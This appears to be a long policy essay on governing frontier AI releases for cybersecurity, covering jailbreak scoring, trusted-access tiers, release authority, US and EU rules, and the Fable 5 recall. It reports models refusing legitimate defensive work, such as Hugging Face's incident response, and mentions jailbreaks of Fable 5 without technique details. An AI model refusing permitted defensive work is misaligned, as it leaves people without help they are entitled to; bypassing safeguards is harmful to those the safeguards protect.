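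The jailbreak behind the June recall would score low on capability gain. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. A regulator who knew this might have asked for a new classifier and left the model on sale. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and a company whose model is off the market has good reason to score a jailbreak low. An outside body should do the scoring when the result decides whether a model stays in use.

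The proposal doesn't yet explain how to combine the four scores. An average could be badly misleading. A jailbreak that gives a novice the skills of an elite hacker but is known to only one researcher would get a moderate score, which would rise as soon as the researcher posted it online. Developers should therefore fix a severe jailbreak while it is still obscure, and reconsider the score whenever the facts change. Capability gain also changes, and usually falls as freely available tools improve.

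### Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

The arrangement also requires deciding who gets trusted access to the less restricted model. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the new organisations include Samsung and NATO.

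Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

This is a sensible way to choose the first 200 partners, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so it couldn't hand-pick partners for long.

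OpenAI began with a wider group. In April, it opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for defensive work, to thousands of developers through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* (2026). *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of the company's announcement, reports thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI relied on identity checks, which it presented as more objective than picking partners.

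The contrast was partly because Mythos Preview was further ahead of what attackers already had. OpenAI was also more selective with models that refuse less. It offered one of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview to people defending critical infrastructure. In August it divided its scheme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for riskier work such as penetration testing, in which a firm attacks a system with its owner's permission.

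### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tightened its access terms again for GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the first testers to get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to admit Daybreak Blue users once it was confident that the model helped defenders without helping attackers too much.

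Everyone else got Astra with stricter safeguards. OpenAI trained the model so that the company can adjust where it starts refusing requests, and sets a more cautious threshold for accounts it considers high-risk. This gives finer control than Anthropic's two products, because the same model can refuse one customer and help another. OpenAI's risk rating can also limit the work of customers who have done nothing wrong.

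OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring of Astra to customers' work, where the monitor can interrupt a task that looks unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or the Codex coding tool may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor could also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and that defenders would have more trouble at first than it ultimately intended.

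The promised expansion has been only partial. Under OpenAI's current terms, Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation is also approved for Daybreak Red. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the request itself has to run under Daybreak Red.

### Current terms

Anthropic has meanwhile made access easier. In October it opened its Cyber Verification Program to applications at three levels, and the programme now includes Mythos 5.2. The table compares the conditions given in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Astra.

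| Tier | Who can apply | Approved work | Access to the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Mythos 5.2, relaxed for defensive work |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Mythos 5.2, relaxed for offensive testing too |
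| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Mythos 5.2, with the fewest limits |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security assessments and vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals |

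The two companies have roughly reversed their positions on access since April. An independent bug hunter can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The same person can apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. Even organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. Neither company says in its terms how many people it has approved.

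Many of the conditions guard against stolen accounts, since a thief who logs in as an approved tester gets the tester's access without being vetted. OpenAI says individuals in Daybreak must verify their identity and use a physical security key. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and replaces long-lived access keys with ones that last at most seven days. From 15 December it will stop accepting such keys in the Defense tier. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

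If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform has more than 75 people in the Red Team tier, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Because the limit applies to each organisation, a thousand organisations could still have 75,000 users between them, and some of those users would probably be dishonest. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that vetting won't prevent all misuse.

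Both companies therefore keep other safeguards after approval. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access if they break its rules. This lets it correct a mistaken approval without taking the model away from everyone else.

### When defenders get refusals

Cyber defenders often need to do things that look like attacks, such as taking malware apart, building an exploit to check that a flaw is real, or searching a network the way an intruder would. Many have found that the leading models often refuse to help with this work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

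In July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to an attack by OpenAI's agents, but the models refused. According to Forlini, Hugging Face said this forced it to turn to an open Chinese model.

The refusals seem to have protected nobody in this case, because a model that anyone can download was good enough for the work. They also came at a bad time, while a company was dealing with an intruder. The restrictions may still be useful in other cases, since an open model that can help a firm respond to an intrusion may be much worse than Mythos at finding new flaws in a well-protected system. But this case is a strong argument for setting the classifiers according to what free models can already do, because blocking a task that a public model does just as well mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules.

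Trusted access would have helped if Hugging Face had already been approved for it. A two-day review is slow for a company under attack. Developers could let companies register in advance for emergency access, turn it on within minutes when a known contact asks, and review the logs afterwards. Advance registration would also make it harder for an attacker to pose as a victim.

Another approach is to give people a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest patches. The customer can't ask Mythos to build an attack, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic is also helping other security companies build Mythos into their products in the same way.

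This is probably the best way to reach the hundreds of thousands of organisations that need help, most of which want repaired software and don't particularly want to use Mythos themselves. But a list of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to attackers, so the supplier still has to check whose code it is scanning. A scanner also can't do much for a team with an unusual problem, which is when direct access to a strong model is most useful.

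### Large companies and foreign users

Selective access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, in an industry where success used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. In August, OpenAI added partners including IBM, Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco to Daybreak, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

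The rules favour established firms, even when nobody intends it. A testing company can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without either, it must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work, so two excellent hackers who started a company last month would not qualify. Glasswing members move into the top tier without a new review for current models, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

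Some of this is unavoidable, because a record of honest work is good evidence and new firms don't have one, but they can start in the lower tier. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, which should help the volunteers Commey expected restriction to delay most.

Both AI companies sell their own security products, which creates a harder problem. Anthropic decides who may build on Mythos while selling Claude Security, and OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for outside products that let customers prompt the model directly. This rule has a good safety reason, but it also holds back possible competitors. Publishing the reasons for refusals and letting applicants appeal to somebody outside the company would make it easier to tell a safety decision from a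 commercial one.

Foreign users have had less access from the start, although Glasswing was international. When Mythos 5 returned after the June recall, it went first to a set of US organisations, and Mythos 5.1 was also limited to US organisations at launch. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for its Specialized tier. OpenAI has promised Daybreak Blue to every verified government entity in the US, including local and tribal ones.

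Besides nationality, Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over access and whether someone might divert the model to another use. It is also wary of organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are real risks, and a developer in San Francisco will find it harder to check a small company in Nairobi than one in Boston.

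Foreign users still benefit from much of the work. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, people in Nairobi get the same update as people in Boston. But American partners have little reason to scan payroll software that only Kenyan hospitals use. If the software's owners can't get access to Mythos, they may well download an open model, as Hugging Face did, and the model's developer can't withdraw it if something goes wrong.

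## Deciding who has authority over a release

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, to the public. It had concluded that Sol was below the most dangerous cybersecurity level in its safety framework, so the framework would have allowed a public release. The Trump administration wanted more time and asked OpenAI to start with a small group. About 20 organisations got the model that day, and the public got it 13 days later.

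The final say over a release could belong to the developer, to an outside evaluator or to the state.

| | Developer | Outside evaluator | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Training data, logs, internal incidents and customers | Whatever the developer shows it, often for a few weeks | What developers hand over, plus secret intelligence about attackers |
| What it can block | Any release of its own models | Nothing, unless a law or contract gives it that power | Whatever the law allows, and more through informal pressure |
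| Reasons to say yes | Revenue, and fear of rivals | The developer may pay its fees or control its access | National competition, and good relations with industry |
| Reasons to say no | Lawsuits, bad publicity and unhappy staff | Its reputation for independence | Blame for a disaster that it approved |

A developer knows the most about its model but mostly counts its own gains and losses, so it will tend to release too early. Officials often have the opposite bias, because Congress will want to know who approved a model that attackers used to shut down a port, but probably nobody will ever connect a hospital hack to a better model arriving a month late.

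### Company frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets conditions for releasing a model. The frameworks list dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of ability.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete attack by itself. The company therefore placed it below Critical.

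Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level. The September 2025 version extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports, and the policy's triggers also depend on what a model can do.

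None of these frameworks sets a number of users, sessions or dependent customers at which the company must test again, so growth from one million users to 100 million need not trigger new testing or review. The frameworks address the scope of deployment only loosely. Google DeepMind distinguishes large-scale internal use from smaller trials, and OpenAI's framework calls for a new review when deployment conditions change so much that the old review no longer fits, for example when the company allows fine-tuning or publishes the weights.

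Basing tests on a system's capability alone, regardless of how many people use it, is defensible for catastrophic misuse, since a million users probably already include someone dangerous. It makes much less sense for persuasion or dependence, which grow with the number of users. A company could fix this without changing its capability levels by adding a rule to repeat certain tests whenever use grows tenfold.

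A developer's own release gate can stop a launch, as when OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company that wrote the rules can also rewrite them, and it may want different things from legislators than its framework suggests. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. He thought it much weaker than a rival House bill, and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic has pushed for costly safety rules in the past, but even a cautious developer's interests differ from the public's.

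### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer missed or preferred not to look for, but they usually can't do much about them. When AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, it could tell Anthropic but had no power to delay the launch.

The other weakness is access to models. Earlier agreements with the US standards agency NIST gave it access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for public reporting of the tests and didn't include every leading developer. A developer that expected bad results could decline to take part.

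The US has since added a role for private auditors through a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Each company would adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Under the accord's terms, Congress might eventually write these steps into law.

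Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

These auditors will check a company's controls but won't decide whether a particular model should be released. An auditor might find that a company follows its release procedure perfectly even though the procedure is too lax. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 crash, banks likewise chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and many of those ratings turned out to be far too high.

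Having the auditor report directly to the board helps a little, because the findings don't have to go through executives who are trying to meet a launch date. It would help more if someone outside the company chose the auditor, and if the auditor could publish a serious objection that the board ignored.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations called for the government to set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. They didn't ask for licensing, so a company could presumably release a model that met the standards without anyone's permission.

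### The EU Code of Practice

The EU lets the developer make the first decision about release but allows the state to intervene. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess the most serious risks before putting a model on the market, and to release it only if it judges those risks acceptable.

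The Code lists staged access among the possible safety measures. A developer might initially limit its API to vetted users, widen access as monitoring after launch produces evidence, or withhold the weights at first. This is close to a stage-gate tied to how widely the system is deployed. But staging is only one of the Code's examples, alongside others such as filtering training data and teaching the model to refuse, so a developer can comply without it. The Code also doesn't specify how much monitoring would justify widening access.

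The European Commission's AI Office can ask for information and conduct its own evaluations of a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is most useful for models that run on the developer's own servers. If the developer has published the weights, a recall order can remove the official download page but not the copies other people have downloaded.

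### Executive Order 14409

The American system began with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In it, he promised not to create a licence. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show those models to the government early.

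The executive order published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes this timing correctly. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story, instead puts the review at up to 30 days before public release, which is a later step.

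Suppose a developer wants to give partners access to a model on 1 September and the public access on 1 October. Under the order's actual wording, the government could get the model on 2 August, rather than on 1 September as the order is commonly read. The order also doesn't say how long partners should have the model before the public does, even though that step is the biggest increase in scope.

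The order also lets developers and the government jointly choose the trusted partners, to make critical infrastructure more secure. But it states that nothing in that section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, then, the government can examine a model and offer advice, but the developer decides whether to release it.

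The scheme counts a system as a covered model only if it is good at hacking, so a chatbot that manipulated 50 million people would not qualify without that ability. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The first big test came before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, which led the company to take them offline. Two weeks later OpenAI previewed its plans for GPT-5.6 to the government and agreed to the limited launch.

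Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government customers' names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI expected to extend the list the following week. It described the arrangement as voluntary and temporary, and said it shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, companies and cyber defenders.

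The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approval also involved the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. Quartz reports that he described "a collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI dealt with them. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July.

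This was a fairly reasonable staged release. The delay was short, customers still had the previous model, and OpenAI used the time for more testing by human experts. It also wanted to find out whether its safeguards interrupted legitimate work, which is hard to learn without real users. But 20 partners could reveal little about rare dangers in 13 days, so the decision had to depend mainly on tests by CAISI and OpenAI.

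As a way of making decisions, it was much worse. Nobody had published a standard that Sol had to meet, a deadline for the review or a way to appeal. In theory, OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview, argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system.

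The arrangement also gave the government a legal advantage, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. Just Security, a law and policy site, explains that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory licence without relying on an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or getting a new one from Congress. It expected the courts to stop any attempt quickly. The weak legal basis for a formal licence may have made informal pressure more attractive.

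### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

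Outside observers can't tell whether a given model went through this process, because the threshold for a covered model is classified. Even a developer with a strong coding model may have to ask the government whether the rules apply to it.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills under consideration by early December 2026, all of which would put the process into law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

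| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Formally, only the developer |
| September accord | The developer, with an auditor checking its controls | The developer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
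| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that amounts to a full licensing system. The difference matters most when the regulator does nothing, because MONITOR bars a model's release until somebody approves it, while SAFE lets a model that meets the government's standards go out unless the secretary stops it. A budget dispute shut down the US government for 43 days in late 2025. A similar shutdown under MONITOR could halt every advanced release in the country, unless the law made an exception.

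SAFE goes further in other ways. Its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally, a step the other proposals in the table largely leave to the developer. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight, so it could ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability is useful because it makes developers bear more of the losses they would otherwise ignore.

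SAFE's three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had published an outline on 19 November. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months, which is longer than the time between GPT-5's release and December 2026.

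The FRONTIER Act has changed since it was introduced in July. The original bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, with requirements based on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the original bill's Republican sponsor, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

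A developer's size is a poor substitute for deployment scope. A large company might be testing a model on 30 employees, while a start-up with a dozen staff might be about to publish weights that a million people will download. All three bills start from how advanced or dangerous a model is, which is a sensible way to decide what needs a gate. SAFE comes closest to varying its gates with scope, because it covers internal use and outside release separately. None of the bills is known to require a new decision when a model goes from a thousand users to a hundred million.

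Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes better review criteria. Reviewers would use a capability threshold only as a first screen, then consider how the developer releases the model (including whether it publishes the weights), how widely people will use it, and how training after the review has changed it.

### Dividing the decision by stage

Different parties can make different decisions about a model. A developer could decide for itself when to expand access from 50 employees to 500, or from 20 vetted partners to 200, provided that it kept records and could quickly reverse the expansion. These steps are frequent, and a mistake is usually easy to correct.

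A developer should also need an outside evaluator's agreement before the general release of a model with dangerous abilities. If the evaluator objected, the developer could fix the model or take the dispute to the regulator. The state would settle those disputes and decide whether to approve publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, because publication can't be undone.

This division would leave most commercial choices to companies, and officials would make perhaps a few dozen decisions a year instead of hundreds. Its main weakness is in the early stages inside the company, where a powerful model can do a lot of damage with very few users. At those stages, the developer should at least have to tell the regulator what it is doing. SAFE's embedded evaluators would be a stronger check.

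### Secrecy and discretion

Critics of the current American system mostly object to how much freedom it gives officials. Dean Ball, who drafted the transparency bill described earlier, has argued that the US has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules, according to Roytburg and Nolan. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the example of an administration secretly deciding that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not, which would give Republicans a much better model before an election.

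The government has some good reasons to keep its exact hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which systems the models can break into. But these reasons don't justify hiding the rules. The administration could publish its deadlines, the kinds of danger it considers, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it, just as an exam board publishes its syllabus, pass mark and appeals procedure without giving away next year's paper.

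The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict models, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It would leave the power in place but wants Congress to make it temporary and to require disclosure and court review, possibly with a congressional override.

Tech Policy Press also calls for a maximum length for reviews, with release as the default when time runs out. This would stop officials from blocking a product by ignoring it. The default seems right for a hosted model, because the government can still ask for changes later. It would be reckless for open weights, because a missed deadline could cause a release that nobody can undo. A better rule would let a model move up by one reversible stage when the deadline passes, for example from vetted partners to the public, but never from hosted access to open weights.

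### Favour to incumbents

Large companies can cope with a required review before release more easily than small ones. If a review costs a developer $2 million in staff and lawyers, that is 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion and 20 percent for one with $10 million. Keeping the review's criteria secret makes this worse, because a small developer can't prepare for a test when only its competitors know what is in it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the unpublished framework while open-source developers were largely left out.

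For now, these rules mostly don't affect small companies, because they apply only to a handful of the most advanced models, which few small companies can afford to train. But DeepSeek has shown that a company can reach the frontier for much less than legislators expect. Exempting small developers altogether would be a mistake, since their models can be just as dangerous. It would be better for the government to pay for their tests and keep their paperwork short.

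Big companies may like rules that burden their rivals or keep them out, but they don't like rules that can stop their own launches. OpenAI objected to the process it went through in June, and Hashim complained that Anthropic's bill was too weak.

Favouritism between large companies is perhaps the greater danger. A two-week delay can decide which of two similar models becomes the standard tool at thousands of firms. In July, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still talking to the administration about the government possibly taking a stake in it. If the government is going to approve releases, it shouldn't own shares in the companies that need its approval, because a government that owned part of OpenAI would profit when it approved OpenAI's models quickly and Anthropic's slowly.

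### Weak evaluators

The state can only make good decisions if it has people who understand the models. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, thought it lacked them in June. According to PYMNTS, he said that officials had been dismissive of the risks and so had hired no experts and done no preparation, which left an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan worked for the other party, but the GPT-5.6 review gives his claim some support, since CAISI needed OpenAI's staff to come and answer its questions. That is normal in any technical review, but it becomes a problem when the evaluators can't check the answers.

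The executive order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work. It also warned that storing sensitive details about many models together on federal computers would create an attractive target for hackers.

A small agency could quickly fall behind. Suppose it has 20 testers, and each review takes four of them a month. It can then do 60 reviews a year. If six companies each release a new model or a significant update every two weeks, they will produce 156 releases a year, and the backlog will grow by 96 a year. The agency will have to rush reviews, delay releases or let most of them go unreviewed.

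This is another reason to tie reviews to scope and danger. If the agency has to review only one release in five, it has about 31 reviews a year and can spend twice as long on each. Congress could also pay for more testers. Independent verification organisations, which MONITOR and FRONTIER would use, can probably hire faster than a government agency because they can offer higher salaries. But the agency would still need enough expertise of its own to notice when one of these organisations does a bad job.

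A shortage of evaluators is a good reason not to give the state a veto over every release straight away. It is a weaker reason to rule out a veto altogether, because few experts will join an agency that has nothing to decide.

### Prior restraint and free speech

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the US government to block speech in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

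The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about what officials could demand in return for approval. A developer earns nothing from a new model until its release, so it has a strong reason to accept almost any condition. The government might begin with reasonable safety requirements and later ask for changes to what the model says about politics. The institute compares this to China, where the state decides which AI products people can use and what they may say.

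This concern is plausible. The Trump administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine secret demands about content as a condition of release. A law could reduce the danger by allowing officials to block a model only for abilities on a published list, such as breaking into well-protected systems without human help. A demand to change a model's answers about abortion would then be easy to recognise and challenge in court, because those answers have no bearing on whether the model can hack a power station.

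It isn't clear that releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the government could not require a licence before a mathematician published encryption code, partly because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court could decide. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and many people use models to write and to find things out.

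Courts sometimes allow a system of advance approval, even for speech, if it has strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film-licensing system and explained what an acceptable one would need. The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time and must prove that the ban is justified, and the court must decide quickly. A release gate with a deadline, published criteria and fast judicial review would closely resemble such a system. The system that OpenAI went through in June had none of these three features.

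The government's case for requiring approval before release is strongest for hosted models with dangerous abilities. Stopping a company from selling a service that can break into banks looks more like regulating a product than censoring a book, and the developer can still publish its research. The case is harder to make for open weights, because putting a file online for anyone to read and modify is much closer to publishing. But advance approval is also most valuable for open weights, since punishing the developer afterwards doesn't get the weights back. To block an open release, a government would probably need more than a general fear of powerful AI. It would probably need specific evidence of what people could do with that model, such as a test in which ordinary users with the weights carried out a serious attack.

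## Narrowing or withdrawing a system already in use

Developers that expand a release in stages usually assume they can go back a stage if something goes wrong. Whether they can depends mostly on what they arranged before expanding.

Whoever is in charge of a deployed model can withdraw it from everybody or only narrow its use. Narrowing disrupts users less, so it will probably happen sooner. But each kind of narrowing needs its own preparation.

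| What the developer narrows | Example | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Only hospitals keep access | A record of which accounts belong to hospitals |
| Place | Access stops in one country | Location data that people can't easily fake |
| Abilities | A medical chatbot stops answering questions about doses | A classifier that recognises those questions |
| Permissions | An agent can draft prescriptions but not send them | Control over the agent's tools |
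| Volume | Each account gets 50 requests a day | A way to stop people opening extra accounts |
| Everything | Everybody goes back to last year's model | The old model, ready to run at full scale |

### What to arrange before expanding

Access must be revocable, so the model has to run on servers that the developer or a cooperative partner controls. Any cloud company that resells the model must also be able to cut off access.

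The developer should also decide which groups of users it might have to separate, such as adults from teenagers or vetted security firms from everyone else, and collect enough information to tell them apart, which may not require their names.

Withdrawing a model requires a fallback that can do most of the same work and that customers will accept, which depends partly on their own rules. After the Fable 5 recall in June 2026, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to check whether their contracts, data rules or validation procedures required a review before they switched models. It also recommended listing every internal tool that calls a model, directly or indirectly, and recording when access stopped and what replaced the model. A company that makes this list after the shutdown will probably miss some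 tools until they break.

Contracts should give customers notice of an ordinary retirement, perhaps three months, but let the developer narrow access immediately, without paying a penalty, if there is a safety problem. Otherwise, a dispute over compensation could delay the restriction while the model is still running.

A developer has to rehearse narrowing or withdrawing a system. It could move 1 percent of its traffic back to the old model for an hour each month and see what breaks. One named person, with a deputy, should have the authority to order a withdrawal without waiting for the chief executive. Ideally, that person's bonus wouldn't depend on the model's sales.

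### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against its use for hacking, and gave selected partners the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

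Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on Thursday 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary. At least five other companies had contacted the administration by Friday morning.

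Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side said the company was told in a call at 1 pm Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

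The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Amazon's cloud service, which also sold the models, posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

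The government worried that the jailbreak let users of a consumer product reach the hacking abilities of Mythos. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

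Relations between Anthropic and officials were already poor. The officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

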